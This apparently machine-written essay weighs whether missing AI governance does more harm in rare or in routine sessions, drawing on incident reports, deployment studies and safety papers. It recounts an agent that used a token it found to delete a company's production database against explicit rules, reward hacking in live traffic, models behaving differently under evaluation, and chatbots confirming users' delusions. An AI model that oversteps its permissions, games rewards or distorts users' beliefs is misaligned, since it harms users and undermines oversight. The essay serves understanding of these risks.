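# Missing AI governance in edge cases and in routine use, and how rare failures are detected

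## The question and the terms it needs

The governance of AI systems in use consists of the rules a system has to follow, the technical measures that enforce them, and the people who monitor the system and can intervene. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than one billion people use the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, and United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* takes its title from the chatbot's traffic in 2025. Most of this use is ordinary, but in the small part that is unusual, a single mistake can be severe. It is an open question whether missing governance does more damage in the few unusual uses or in the many ordinary ones. Some failures are also so rare that a test with a few thousand questions will probably not contain one, but someone still has to find them or at least estimate how often they happen.

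### Two sessions

Someone pastes a letter to a landlord into ChatGPT and asks for a politer version. This is a typical session, since OpenAI lists writing among the leading uses, along with practical guidance and information-seeking. Suppose that no governance applies to it, so there is no safety training, filter, logging or review. Most likely nothing bad happens, because the letter comes back politer and the writer reads it before sending it and can catch a mistake. But if the model occasionally makes up a legal deadline, a few tenants are worse off, and without monitoring nobody learns that the same mistake appears in thousands of other letters.

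The second session took place on April 24, 2026, at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted the company's production database (the live one its customers depend on) and the backups in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. Car rental firms lost reservations, and some could not find records for people arriving to pick up a car.

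The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'* describes the task as routine until the agent ran into a credential mismatch. The agent then found an API token (a key that lets software give commands to an online service) elsewhere in the system and used it to delete the data. Some written governance did apply. Jer Crane, the founder, wrote that Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's own project rules both prohibited destructive commands, according to HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*. But nothing enforced these rules, and Crane called such instructions "advisory, not enforcing". There was no confirmation prompt, no warning that the data was live, and no limit on what the token could do.

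Most of this rests on Crane's own account, and press reports differ on how much data was recovered. The Indian Express reported that PocketOS restored a partial backup with significant gaps, while Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* reported that the company recovered its data two days later. Either way, one enforced limit on one token would probably have saved the PocketOS database, but no single measure would have a comparable effect on the letter, where any damage comes from repetition.

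### The governance of a session

A session is one continuous use of an AI system, either a conversation or an agent's run on a task. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Governance of a session means the rules, safeguards, monitoring, human review and power to intervene that apply to it. A failure is behaviour that is unacceptable to the developer or under the applicable rules. A safeguard is a specific measure that prevents, blocks or limits a failure, such as safety training, an output filter or an access token without permission to delete. A monitor is a system that examines live or logged sessions and flags suspected failures. In human review, a person checks an action before it happens or reads the transcript afterwards. The power to intervene is the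 ability to stop a run or reverse it.

This definition excludes much of what people call AI governance. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes human oversight of a running system from design reviews, audits, post-market monitoring and organisational governance. These other forms of governance largely determine which safeguards a session will have, but they don't themselves stop a deletion that is under way.

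*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that act in the physical world, lists in detail what governance does during a run. Its governance layer admits or refuses capabilities, checks proposed actions against policy, monitors their execution, interrupts when something looks anomalous, starts a rollback or recovery, handles human approval and override, and keeps the log. The paper writes the state of governance at time *t* as *R*ₜ = (Πₜ, Γₜ, Ωₜ, Λₜ), where Πₜ is the policies in force, Γₜ the context (including who holds authority), Ωₜ the incoming observations, and Λₜ the interventions (approvals, interruptions, rollbacks). The subscript matters because governance can be present when a session starts and missing at the one step where it is needed, which is a fair description of PocketOS.

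In a conversation like the landlord's, a person reads the answer before it has any effect. An agent acts between human checks, and Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives this as one reason agents have more room to misread what the user wanted. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* divides an agent's run into specification, action and inspection, and locates the difficulty in the action phase. Supervising every step removes the autonomy that made the agent worth using, while looser supervision misses failures that develop only over many actions. Speed makes this worse, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that rollback, a usual remedy, may be impossible once an agent has done something irreversible.

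Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions of agents, from its public API. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one kind of safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The figure for human involvement is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes saw a human where there was none. Because Anthropic cannot reliably link separate API requests into sessions, the percentages are shares of tool calls, and a long run with many calls counts more than a short one. The 80% figure also doesn't show whether agents had the right safeguards.

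A person can review an agent's work without approving each step. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that what matters is being in a position to intervene. That seems right, though the interruption rate doesn't measure whether people interrupted at the right moments.

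### What counts as an edge case

Routine use means the common kinds of sessions that make up most traffic. The term "edge case" comes from engineering, and *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, found that the people who test self-driving cars have not agreed on what it means. One definition it quotes, from Koopman and colleagues, is a rare situation that still needs specific design attention. "Rare" is relative here, because a given driver might never encounter the situation, but it happens often enough across a whole deployed fleet to be a problem for the manufacturer.

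Later authors widened the definition to include novelty, which is different from rarity. E-scooters were an edge case when they first appeared on the streets, but they soon became common. A kind of AI session can also be new to the developer and common within months. OpenAI reports that multimedia use of ChatGPT rose to 7.8% of messages after the release of a new image generator in April 2026. Distribution shift is the statistical term for a difference between the inputs a system was trained or tested on and those it receives in use.

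An event can be unforeseeable without being potentially harmful. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) reserves the word "critical" for scenarios with a potential for harm. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2019) gives the example of an aircraft that suddenly enters the camera image, which is unforeseeable but which the car can safely ignore.

An edge case may be a session that is infrequent, unfamiliar (unlike the developer's training and test data), or unusually high in stakes, and a session often has one of these properties without the others. A request for a limerick in Old Norse is infrequent but harmless. A question about how much fever medicine to give a small child is very predictable, but a wrong answer could be grave. Agents' routine work can also be risky. Software engineering makes up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's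 sample, and putting a bug fix into a live web application is everyday work in that field, yet Anthropic lists it among its examples of actions with higher average risk, at 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 10. Anyone who claims that edge cases cause most of the harm therefore has to say which kind they mean, because evidence that unfamiliar requests go wrong more often doesn't directly apply to common, high-stakes requests like the fever medicine question.

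### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A failure can be rare because the request that triggers it is rare, or because an ordinary request only occasionally gets a bad answer. The second can happen because language models normally draw their answers at random from a range of likely ones, so the quality of the answer can vary even when the wording of the request doesn't change.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses elicitation probability, which can distinguish rare inputs from rare outputs. A query's elicitation probability is the probability that it makes the model produce a given behaviour. Researchers can estimate it by sending the query many times and counting how often the behaviour occurs. Jones, Tong and colleagues found that many queries have small but nonzero elicitation probabilities, including some that the model nearly always refuses. A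 rare input is an uncommon query with a high elicitation probability, while a rare output comes from a common query with a very low one.

Prevalence, the share of sessions or responses that contain a given failure, does not show whether the failure is confined to edge cases or spread across routine use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured a behaviour they call "calculator hacking" in real ChatGPT traffic. It is a form of reward hacking, which means satisfying whatever the training process rewarded without doing the task as intended. It occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses, or about one in 2,800. The rate would be the same whether every request carried the same small risk or one request in 2,800 triggered the behaviour every time, and the truth is probably somewhere in between. The distinction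 affects the fix, because a filter on requests may catch concentrated failures, while scattered ones call for a check on answers or a change to the model.

Single cases are harder to classify. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, lost a year of lecture notes and his current syllabus to an agent he had asked to renumber pages, though he recovered the files through Dropbox. This looks like an ordinary input with a rare, severe output, but one event isn't enough to estimate a rate. An agent's input also includes whatever it encounters during the task. PocketOS, for example, gave its agent a routine task, and the agent encountered a credential mismatch later.

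### The arithmetic of scale

Let *p* be the probability that a session contains a failure, and *n* the number of sessions. The expected number of failures is *np*. If the sessions are independent, each one passes without failure with probability 1 − *p*, all of them do so with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the probability of failure per session is *p* = 1 in a million and there are *n* = 1 million sessions, the expected number of failures is one. The chance of no failures is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, which is about 1/*e*, or 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%. A test of 1,000 sessions would show the failure with a probability of about 0.1%, and working out what can be concluded from a clean test of that size requires sampling statistics. At 2.5 billion messages a day, the same probability per message would produce about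 2,500 failures daily.

Elicitation probabilities vary across real queries, so Jones and colleagues use the general form, 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), where *p*ᵢ is the elicitation probability of query *i*. They call the result the aggregate risk. It can be high even when no single query looks dangerous, since small probabilities add up over enough queries.

The formula's weak point is its assumption that sessions fail independently. Sessions share a model, so a faulty update or a trick that users copy from one another can affect many at once. The expected number of failures is still *np*, but the chance of seeing at least one is no longer 63%. Suppose that failures come in batches of a hundred, still averaging one per million sessions. A million sessions then have only about a 1% chance of including a batch. The record stays clean the other 99% of the time, which may mislead people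 about the risk of a batch.

The formulas count failures but don't measure their severity. Tail risk is the risk from very unlikely but severe events. Whether it outweighs many small errors depends on whether harm is measured per session or in total.

### Finding, estimating and preventing

Engineers who validate aircraft and cars have long treated searching for a failure and measuring its probability as separate tasks. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) formally defines three tasks. Falsification looks for any disturbance in the environment that makes the system violate its specification. The second task looks for the most likely such disturbance. The third estimates the probability of failure, which is the total probability, in the real environment, of all the disturbances that cause one. A single counterexample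 completes the first task but contributes almost nothing to the third. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that searches also tend to settle on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave the others unexplored.

Developers usually search for failures in language models with stress tests, which use inputs chosen because they are likely to cause failure. If 300 out of 1,000 such prompts cause failures, the developer has found a weakness. The 30% is not a prevalence, because nobody knows how often prompts like these arrive in real use. Williams and colleagues make the same distinction between two purposes of pre-release tests, trying the model in very unlikely situations and learning what it will do in deployment and how often. They also note that a model may recognise that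 it is being tested and behave differently, which is called evaluation awareness, so even a representative set of questions can give the wrong rate.

Both tasks need someone to decide what counts as a failure. For aircraft, the definition can be exact. One specification in Corso and colleagues' survey is that two planes must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Misleading answers have no such measure, so a grader, either a person or another model, has to label each response as a failure or not, and the grader's mistakes affect the estimate. When the failure is very rare, a few false alarms can outnumber the real cases.

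Some safeguards can prevent a failure that no one has seen and whose frequency is unknown. For example, an access token without permission to delete databases works no matter how often agents try to delete one. Other safeguards, such as a filter for one kind of request, can be designed only after someone has found the problem. The detection delay is the time between a failure and its discovery by someone able to act on it. This delay is likely to be short for an emptied database, but an invented deadline in one letter out of ten thousand could go unnoticed for months.

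## The theoretical case for rare sessions and for routine use

The argument that missing governance does most of its damage in rare sessions has four premises: failures differ enormously in severity, the worst harms are irreversible, a small number of sessions contain most of these harms, and safeguards work in those sessions. The last premise is needed because a missing safeguard does no damage if it would have failed anyway. Someone who accepts all four will want a developer to concentrate on the rare sessions and tolerate some errors in ordinary ones. All four are partly true, but each needs a qualification, and together the qualifications leave the conclusion open.

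### The four premises

AI failures clearly vary in severity. An invented deadline in a letter causes a tenant some trouble, while a deleted database can stop a company from operating. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring the actions of AI agents, gives each type of action an irreversibility weight. Reading or searching gets 0, sending an email 0.80, a committed financial transaction 0.90, and a permanent deletion 1. A weight of 0 rules out an insurance claim, so an agent that only looks things up can't cause a claimable loss. But these weights are suggested defaults, and the size of the loss depends on other factors, such as how far the damage spreads. Anthropic's risk scores for agents' actions don't settle the size either, because the scale runs only from 1 to 10. The case for rare sessions depends on how many times worse the bad failure is than the ordinary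 one, and neither scale can show whether the answer is ten or a million.

Irreversibility is a poor measure of severity. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, which can't be unsent but rarely ruins anyone. The PocketOS deletion was severe, but the company recovered at least part of its data. Reversibility also depends on governance. The insurance paper gives a deletion with a restore path a value of 0.70 instead of 1, and advises companies to change the defaults where backups, transaction logs or approval steps make a difference. An irreversible harm may therefore result more from a missing backup than from an unusual session.

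An irreversible failure leaves no chance to learn from the mistake. Carlsmith bases the most extreme form of the case for rare sessions on this point in *Giving AIs safe motivations*. He uses "dangerous inputs" to mean situations in which an advanced AI system could escape human control if it tried. A developer can't test directly whether the system would decline to try, because a failed test would itself be the catastrophe. The developer has to train and test on safe inputs and rely on the good behaviour carrying over to dangerous ones, a problem Carlsmith calls "generalization without room for mistakes". The problem gets harder as systems become more capable, because a system that is very good at hacking or manipulation has dangerous options in more situations, which leaves fewer safe inputs to test.

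If Carlsmith is right, a handful of sessions could matter more than all the others put together. But he qualifies the argument. People can be confident that a close friend wouldn't kill them even if the friend has never had the opportunity, and the first moon landing succeeded without a practice landing. The system also needs to behave well only on the dangerous inputs it will receive, not on every conceivable one. And the argument applies to systems for which escape is a real option, so we can infer little from it about how harm is distributed across the sessions of an ordinary writing assistant.

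If edge cases are high-stakes sessions, severe harms occur in them almost by definition, but such sessions may not be rare. If edge cases are unfamiliar sessions, only measured rates of harm can support the claim that most severe harm occurs in them. Some severe harms may also build up over thousands of sessions, without any single session containing them.

The last premise is that safeguards work in unusual sessions. Enforced limits, like the one PocketOS lacked, generally do, but human review and safety training are less dependable. On Anthropic's public API, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% for highly complex tasks. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. The figures suggest that oversight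 can decrease when a task is hard to follow, although complex tasks aren't necessarily rare or high in stakes. Claude Code partly makes up for the reduced oversight by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic warns that it may not stop at the right moments.

Safety training is vulnerable to distribution shift. Carlsmith notes that developers still struggle to make models resist jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training), even though the models can behave correctly and people can recognise when they don't. The premise therefore holds for enforced limits on what an agent can do, but it is much less secure for safeguards that rely on the model's judgement or a person's attention.

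### What a safeguard is worth

A formula makes it easier to see how the premises combine. Sort sessions into kinds, and for each kind *i* let *n*ᵢ be the number of sessions, *p*ᵢ the probability of a failure without the safeguard, *s*ᵢ the severity of a failure, and *e*ᵢ the share of failures that the safeguard prevents. The harm it avoids is

*V* = Σᵢ *n*ᵢ *p*ᵢ *s*ᵢ *e*ᵢ.

Multiplying probability by severity is a common way to express risk. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and metrics, expresses an agent's risk as the probability of a violation times its expected severity. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) gives the example of a medical chatbot. If 1% of consultations contain incorrect advice and the average liability claim is $500,000, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation.

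A hypothetical service has one million routine sessions and 100 edge cases. A failure in routine use counts as one unit of harm, and a failure in an edge case counts as 1,000.

| | Routine use | Edge cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Failure probability without the safeguard | 1% | 10% |
| Severity of a failure | 1 | 1,000 |
| Share of failures prevented | 50% | 50% |
| Harm avoided in total | 5,000 | 5,000 |
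| Harm avoided per session | 0.005 | 50 |

The totals are equal, but the safeguard is worth 10,000 times as much in an edge case as in a routine session. Governance therefore matters more in edge cases per session on average, but not in total. People who disagree about whether it matters more in edge cases may agree on every number in the table but mean different things by "matters more".

Whether harm per session or total harm is the more useful figure depends on the decision. Suppose that the reviewer's time and the user's wait together count as one unit of harm for each session a human reviews. Reviewing the 100 edge cases avoids 5,000 units of harm and adds a burden of 100. Reviewing the routine sessions also avoids 5,000 units but adds a burden of a million. A safeguard for routine use is worthwhile only if its burden is below 0.005 units per session, so it will probably be automatic.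 Burdensome measures should therefore be judged by the harm they avoid per session. Total harm is the right figure for deciding whether to switch off a low-burden filter that covers all the routine traffic. In this example, switching it off does as much damage as leaving the edge cases without safeguards.

The two totals are equal only because of the numbers chosen. If edge cases fail 2% of the time instead of 10%, their total falls to 1,000 units. If they still fail 10% of the time but each failure is ten times as severe, the total rises to 50,000. Because the factors are multiplied, a large error in any one of them causes a proportionally large error in the total. The factors for edge cases are also harder to estimate, since there are few sessions to learn from.

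Equal totals can also look very different to the people running the service. If only 0.1% of the edge cases failed, but each failure did 100,000 units of harm, the expected harm avoided would still be 5,000. But even without a safeguard, the chance that all 100 edge cases pass would be 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, so the safeguard would usually look like a waste of money. The routine failures, about 10,000 without a safeguard, would show up every time. The practical difficulty with tail risk is that experience gives almost no sign of the harm until it happens.

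The formula has two weaknesses that more data won't fix. Somebody has to decide that one failure is as bad as 1,000 others, and people may reasonably refuse to weigh invented deadlines against a death in this way. Kasirzadeh lists expected value as one of four ways the word "risk" is used, along with the unwanted event itself, its cause and its probability. The formula also adds up harm session by session, which assumes that the damage from one session doesn't depend on what happens in the others. Much of the case for routine use depends on that assumption being false.

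### Low-stakes decisions and the delay before retraining

In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a setting in which no individual session matters much. He called a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care instead about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) builds on this setting to outline how a developer might argue that a particular system is safe.

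The formal version considers a system that makes *T* decisions in a row. Each output the system could give at a step has an expected utility, which is the average value of what follows if the system gives that output and then behaves as people want at every later step. The number ρ (rho) is an upper bound on how much the choice of a single output can change this expected utility. The developer can train the system on everything up to step *t* before the system has to make decision *t* + *k*, where *k* is the latency, or delay. The aim is a total utility within *O*(ρ*k*√*T*) of that of an aligned model, meaning one that behaves as people want throughout. The *O* means that the shortfall grows no faster than some constant times ρ*k*√*T*.

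The aim is attractive because the bound grows only with the square root of the number of decisions. With ρ = 1, *k* = 100 and the constant set to one, the bound after a million decisions is 100,000 units, or 0.1 per decision. After 100 million decisions it is one million units, or 0.01 per decision. The total keeps growing, but the average loss shrinks towards zero because the system keeps learning from its mistakes.

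Christiano argues for the bound in two steps. The utility of each output assumes good behaviour afterwards, so the total loss is the sum of the losses from single decisions. A standard result about learning from a stream of data then limits that sum to the order of √*T*, provided that the loss function is convex (roughly bowl-shaped). The loss functions of neural networks aren't convex, so this doesn't prove the bound for language models, though Christiano thinks it reasonable to expect something similar. If he's right, distribution shift is much less dangerous in a low-stakes setting, because the system behaves badly only for a while after its inputs change, until retraining corrects it.

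The product ρ*k* is the most damage the system can do before retraining. Suppose a system makes one million decisions a day and each can do at most one unit of harm, equivalent to a flawed letter. If an update introduces a fault into every decision, the damage can reach about 42,000 units if the fault is corrected within an hour and 90 million if it is corrected after 90 days. Even if the fault affects only one decision in 100, the damage over 90 days can reach 900,000 units, as much as 900 of the edge-case failures in the earlier example.

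Because *k* counts decisions rather than days, if a service's traffic doubles, its operators have to correct faults twice as fast to keep ρ*k* the same. Detection delay matters too, since retraining can't remove a fault while the training signal still scores the faulty answers as good. How long detection takes in practice is an empirical question, but the theory already gives a reason to monitor sessions in which nothing dramatic can happen.

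Christiano's version assumes an objective that scores every output correctly. Buhl and colleagues allow for errors that persist after training, and their bound becomes *O*(ρ*k*√*T* + ρε′*T*), where ε′ is the share of cases in which the trained system still makes mistakes. The new term grows in proportion to the number of decisions. If ε′ is 0.1% and the other numbers stay as before, the new term adds only 1,000 units after a million decisions, but it equals the first term after ten billion and exceeds it after that. Plausible wrong answers that graders accept as correct count toward this term, and faster retraining won't remove them.

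Buhl and colleagues also show how a developer can design a consequential use to be low-stakes. In their hypothetical example, an agent does AI research in an offline datacentre, which the developer resets after each run of, say, 12 hours. They pessimistically assume that every error is as harmful as possible, but argue that sabotaging the research would still take some minimum number of bad actions, *Z*. Suppose *Z* is ten, the error rate is 0.1%, and a run contains 1,000 actions. The expected number of errors in a run is one, well short of ten. Without resets, the expected number reaches ten after 10,000 actions.

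Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the argument fails if the runs can coordinate despite the resets. It also doesn't extend to high-stakes settings, where a few errors can cause great harm and correcting the system afterwards comes too late. That supports the case for rare sessions. But by the same analysis, routine use is safe only if the delay is short, errors are recognised and they are kept from adding up. Governance has to provide all three conditions.

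### Harm that accumulates

Christiano himself warned that a world of low-stakes decisions could be very risky. He imagined a society with so many safeguards that any large change must happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. Such a society can still deteriorate piece by piece if people can't understand what the AI systems are doing. This is consistent with his bound, which assumes that the objective distinguishes good changes from bad ones.

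Kasirzadeh applies a similar idea to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects. Under the decisive hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system pursuing a destructive goal. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares these disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together change the climate.

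She illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Years of manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, job losses and rights violations have worn down trust and institutions. An AI-driven cyberattack then takes out power grids on three continents, markets crash, and governments can no longer mount a common response. The collapse still involves a rare event, but in this scenario routine use created the fragility that made the event unrecoverable. In the value formula, the severity of an edge case therefore depends on how many routine failures came before it, so the two totals in the table can't simply be compared as if they were independent.

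Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. That makes a global crisis more plausible, but it doesn't show that the crisis would be unrecoverable. The second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions. She replies that this complexity is realistic and calls for better monitoring and simulations. That may be right, but the scenario remains a thought experiment until someone has built and tested such models. She would keep centralised control over the most advanced AI development to address decisive risks. For accumulative risks, she would add a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they find.

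*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a route to catastrophe that may not involve any failed sessions. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought. A state that lives on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. That reason weakens if AI replaces most of the work. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that don't, and the winners can use their wealth to influence politics and culture in favour of further replacement. People could lose their influence over what happens to them without any AI system seizing power.

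Gradual loss of control might occur even if every session went exactly as its user wished. An agent that does a company's accounts correctly gives a filter or monitor nothing to catch, so these safeguards prevent almost none of the harm. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion. Because gradual loss of control has no single agent or defining event behind it, much of the work of managing it lies downstream, in how society integrates AI and meets people's needs. This is a serious argument for paying attention to ordinary use, though it does little to support adding more safeguards to ordinary sessions.

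Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, disputes the forecast, objecting that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues model only feedback that makes matters worse. Jedlička argues that their societies slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real ones argue, organise and sometimes reverse course. The criticism is fair about emphasis but somewhat overstated. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues directly address why people wouldn't notice and coordinate. They argue that economic, political and cultural pressures reinforce one another, so resistance in one area gives way under pressure from the rest. The main question is whether resistance would grow faster than the dependence on AI that undermines it, and neither side has a model that could settle this.

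The low-stakes analysis supports routine governance more strongly than the accumulative and gradual accounts do. It gives a fairly concrete reason to monitor and correct ordinary sessions, since small errors accumulate during the delay before they are corrected. The other accounts are more speculative, and much of the action recommended in them would take place outside the session.

### Recognising an edge case in time

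Even if the case for rare sessions is sound, nobody can pick these sessions out in advance. The PocketOS session looked routine at the start, so a safeguard reserved for edge cases would have been off, and by the time the session was recognisably unusual, the deletion was seconds away. If edge cases look ordinary until they go wrong, safeguards have to run in every session, and there is largely no need to choose between rare sessions and routine use.

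The usual reply is that safeguards can run in every session, but at different intensities. A check that needs little computation can screen all sessions and pass the worrying ones to a more computationally intensive check or a person. Whether this works depends on how well the first check recognises high stakes. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) measured this for activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity while it processes a text. The model computes this activity anyway, so a probe adds only about a millionth of the computation that a separate language model would need for the same job.

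McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on synthetic examples written by GPT-4o and applied them to Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They then tested the probes on other data, including medical records, mental health conversations and tool use. Overall, the probes did about as well as medium-sized language models on the same task. But when the threshold allowed false alarms on only 1% of low-stakes cases, the best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model detected 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the probes can't serve as standalone monitors where a false alarm directly affects the user. The probes work better as a first filter. In one test, a language model also scored the cases where the probe's scores were least certain, and the two scores were averaged. This combination did better than either method alone with the same amount of compute.

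These tests were easier than real traffic because half of the test cases were high-stakes and the researchers had removed the ambiguous ones. The earlier example, with 100 edge cases among a million routine sessions, shows the effect of having a much smaller share of high-stakes cases. If the edge cases are the high-stakes ones, a probe with the same error rates would flag 43 of them and about 10,000 routine sessions. Fewer than one flag in 200 would be correct, and the other 57 edge cases would get no further attention.

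The filter is more useful than its hit rate suggests. If a review prevents half of the failures in the sessions it covers, reviewing the flagged sessions avoids about 2,200 units of harm, or 0.22 per review. Reviewing sessions at random avoids about 0.01 per review, so even this crude filter makes a reviewer's time more than 20 times as productive. All sessions still need a basic level of protection, because the filter misses more than half of the edge cases. And if each review costs the equivalent of one unit of harm, reviewing every flagged session would still cost more than it saves, so the flagged sessions would have to go through a cheaper check first.

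Operators can match an agent's safeguards to its actions, which avoids having to predict the session at all. The irreversibility weights in the insurance paper work this way. An operator could also let an agent search freely but require confirmation for a permanent deletion, whatever the session looked like beforehand. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes twelve classes of action for agents in finance, ranging from actions without side effects to moving funds, filing regulatory reports, changing access rights and creating further agents. Judged by its actions alone, a fully autonomous agent that can only read is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. The classes also correspond to permission systems that banks already run, so an examiner can check them.

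Under such a scheme, PocketOS wouldn't have needed to foresee the credential mismatch, because the deletion itself would have triggered the check. But several agents can together take an action that none of them could take alone, and a check on each agent's permissions may miss it. Sensitive data can make even a read-only agent considerably riskier. Conversations also often involve no action to classify. When a parent asks how much fever medicine to give a small child, the system only produces text, so the stakes have to be recognised from the words.

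## Where harm occurs in real use, and what safeguards change

No study appears to have measured all the factors in the value formula for both routine and rare sessions, so nobody can yet say from data where a missing safeguard does more total harm. Researchers have measured some of the factors by counting harmful or potentially harmful conversations in real traffic and by comparing the same system with a safeguard on and off.

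### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

In the most detailed count, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025 for signs of disempowerment. They define a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it makes someone's beliefs about reality less accurate, replaces their own value judgements, or leads them to act against their values. For example, the AI might confirm a delusion (reality distortion), issue a moral verdict that the user adopts (value judgement distortion), or write a breakup message that the user sends unchanged (action distortion). Because a transcript rarely reveals what people value or what they did afterwards, the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation could disempower the user.

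Claude Haiku 4.5 removed conversations in which disempowerment was hardly possible, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In its summary of the study, Anthropic reports severe reality distortion in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations, severe value judgement distortion in 1 in 2,100, and severe action distortion in 1 in 6,000. Mild cases were more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70.

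Even at these low severe rates, Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user. They consider 100 million conservative, since ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users. But the estimate applies Claude's rates to a hypothetical service, and the researchers expect rates to vary substantially between assistants.

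Mild reality distortion is about 22 times as common as severe, so the severe conversations account for most of the harm only if each does, on average, more than about 22 times as much damage. The study has no data on how much damage either kind does, but a difference that large seems easy to believe. Failing to correct a mistaken statistic counts as mild, while agreeing with a user that the government is plotting against them counts as severe.

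The counts also depend on the grader. Opus's rating was within one severity level of a human's more than 95% of the time. This is a lenient standard, because a moderate conversation that Opus rates as severe still counts as agreement. Moderate reality distortion is about five times as common as severe, so if Opus rated 5% of the moderate conversations as severe, they would make up about a quarter of the severe total. The Haiku filter lowers the counts, because it missed about a tenth of the conversations with a moderate or severe problem. The rates also come from a model that Anthropic had already trained to give balanced advice, so they measure only the failures that remained.

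The risk was concentrated in certain topics. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic. This supports the idea that harm clusters in a minority of sessions. But relationships are an everyday topic, even if less common than coding, so a developer who reserved safeguards for strange requests would miss the risk in these conversations.

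### From potential harm to actual harm

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred, such as a user who reported sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. They found signs of reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of action distortion in 0.018%, or about 720 and 270 conversations in the sample. The first figure is about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, and the second is only about 2% of those with the same level of action distortion potential. They found no cases of value judgement distortion.

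These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message has little reason to come back and tell the chatbot. They also rest on what users wrote. Some users described financial losses, damaged relationships or legal trouble, but nobody checked what had happened or whether it would have happened without Claude. A person who ends a relationship after talking to an AI system may have been about to end it anyway.

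User ratings can't replace this missing information. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values or judgement, but users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably. A developer who waits for complaints may therefore never learn of this kind of failure.

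Developers often train models on human preferences, so Sharma and colleagues tested whether a standard preference model, which scores responses by how helpful, honest and harmless they are, would discourage disempowering answers. They wrote 360 synthetic prompts that invited such answers, sampled 32 responses to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the preference model to choose among them. This didn't substantially change the rate of disempowering responses. The prompts weren't representative of real use, but the result suggests that a general training signal may do little to prevent this specific failure.

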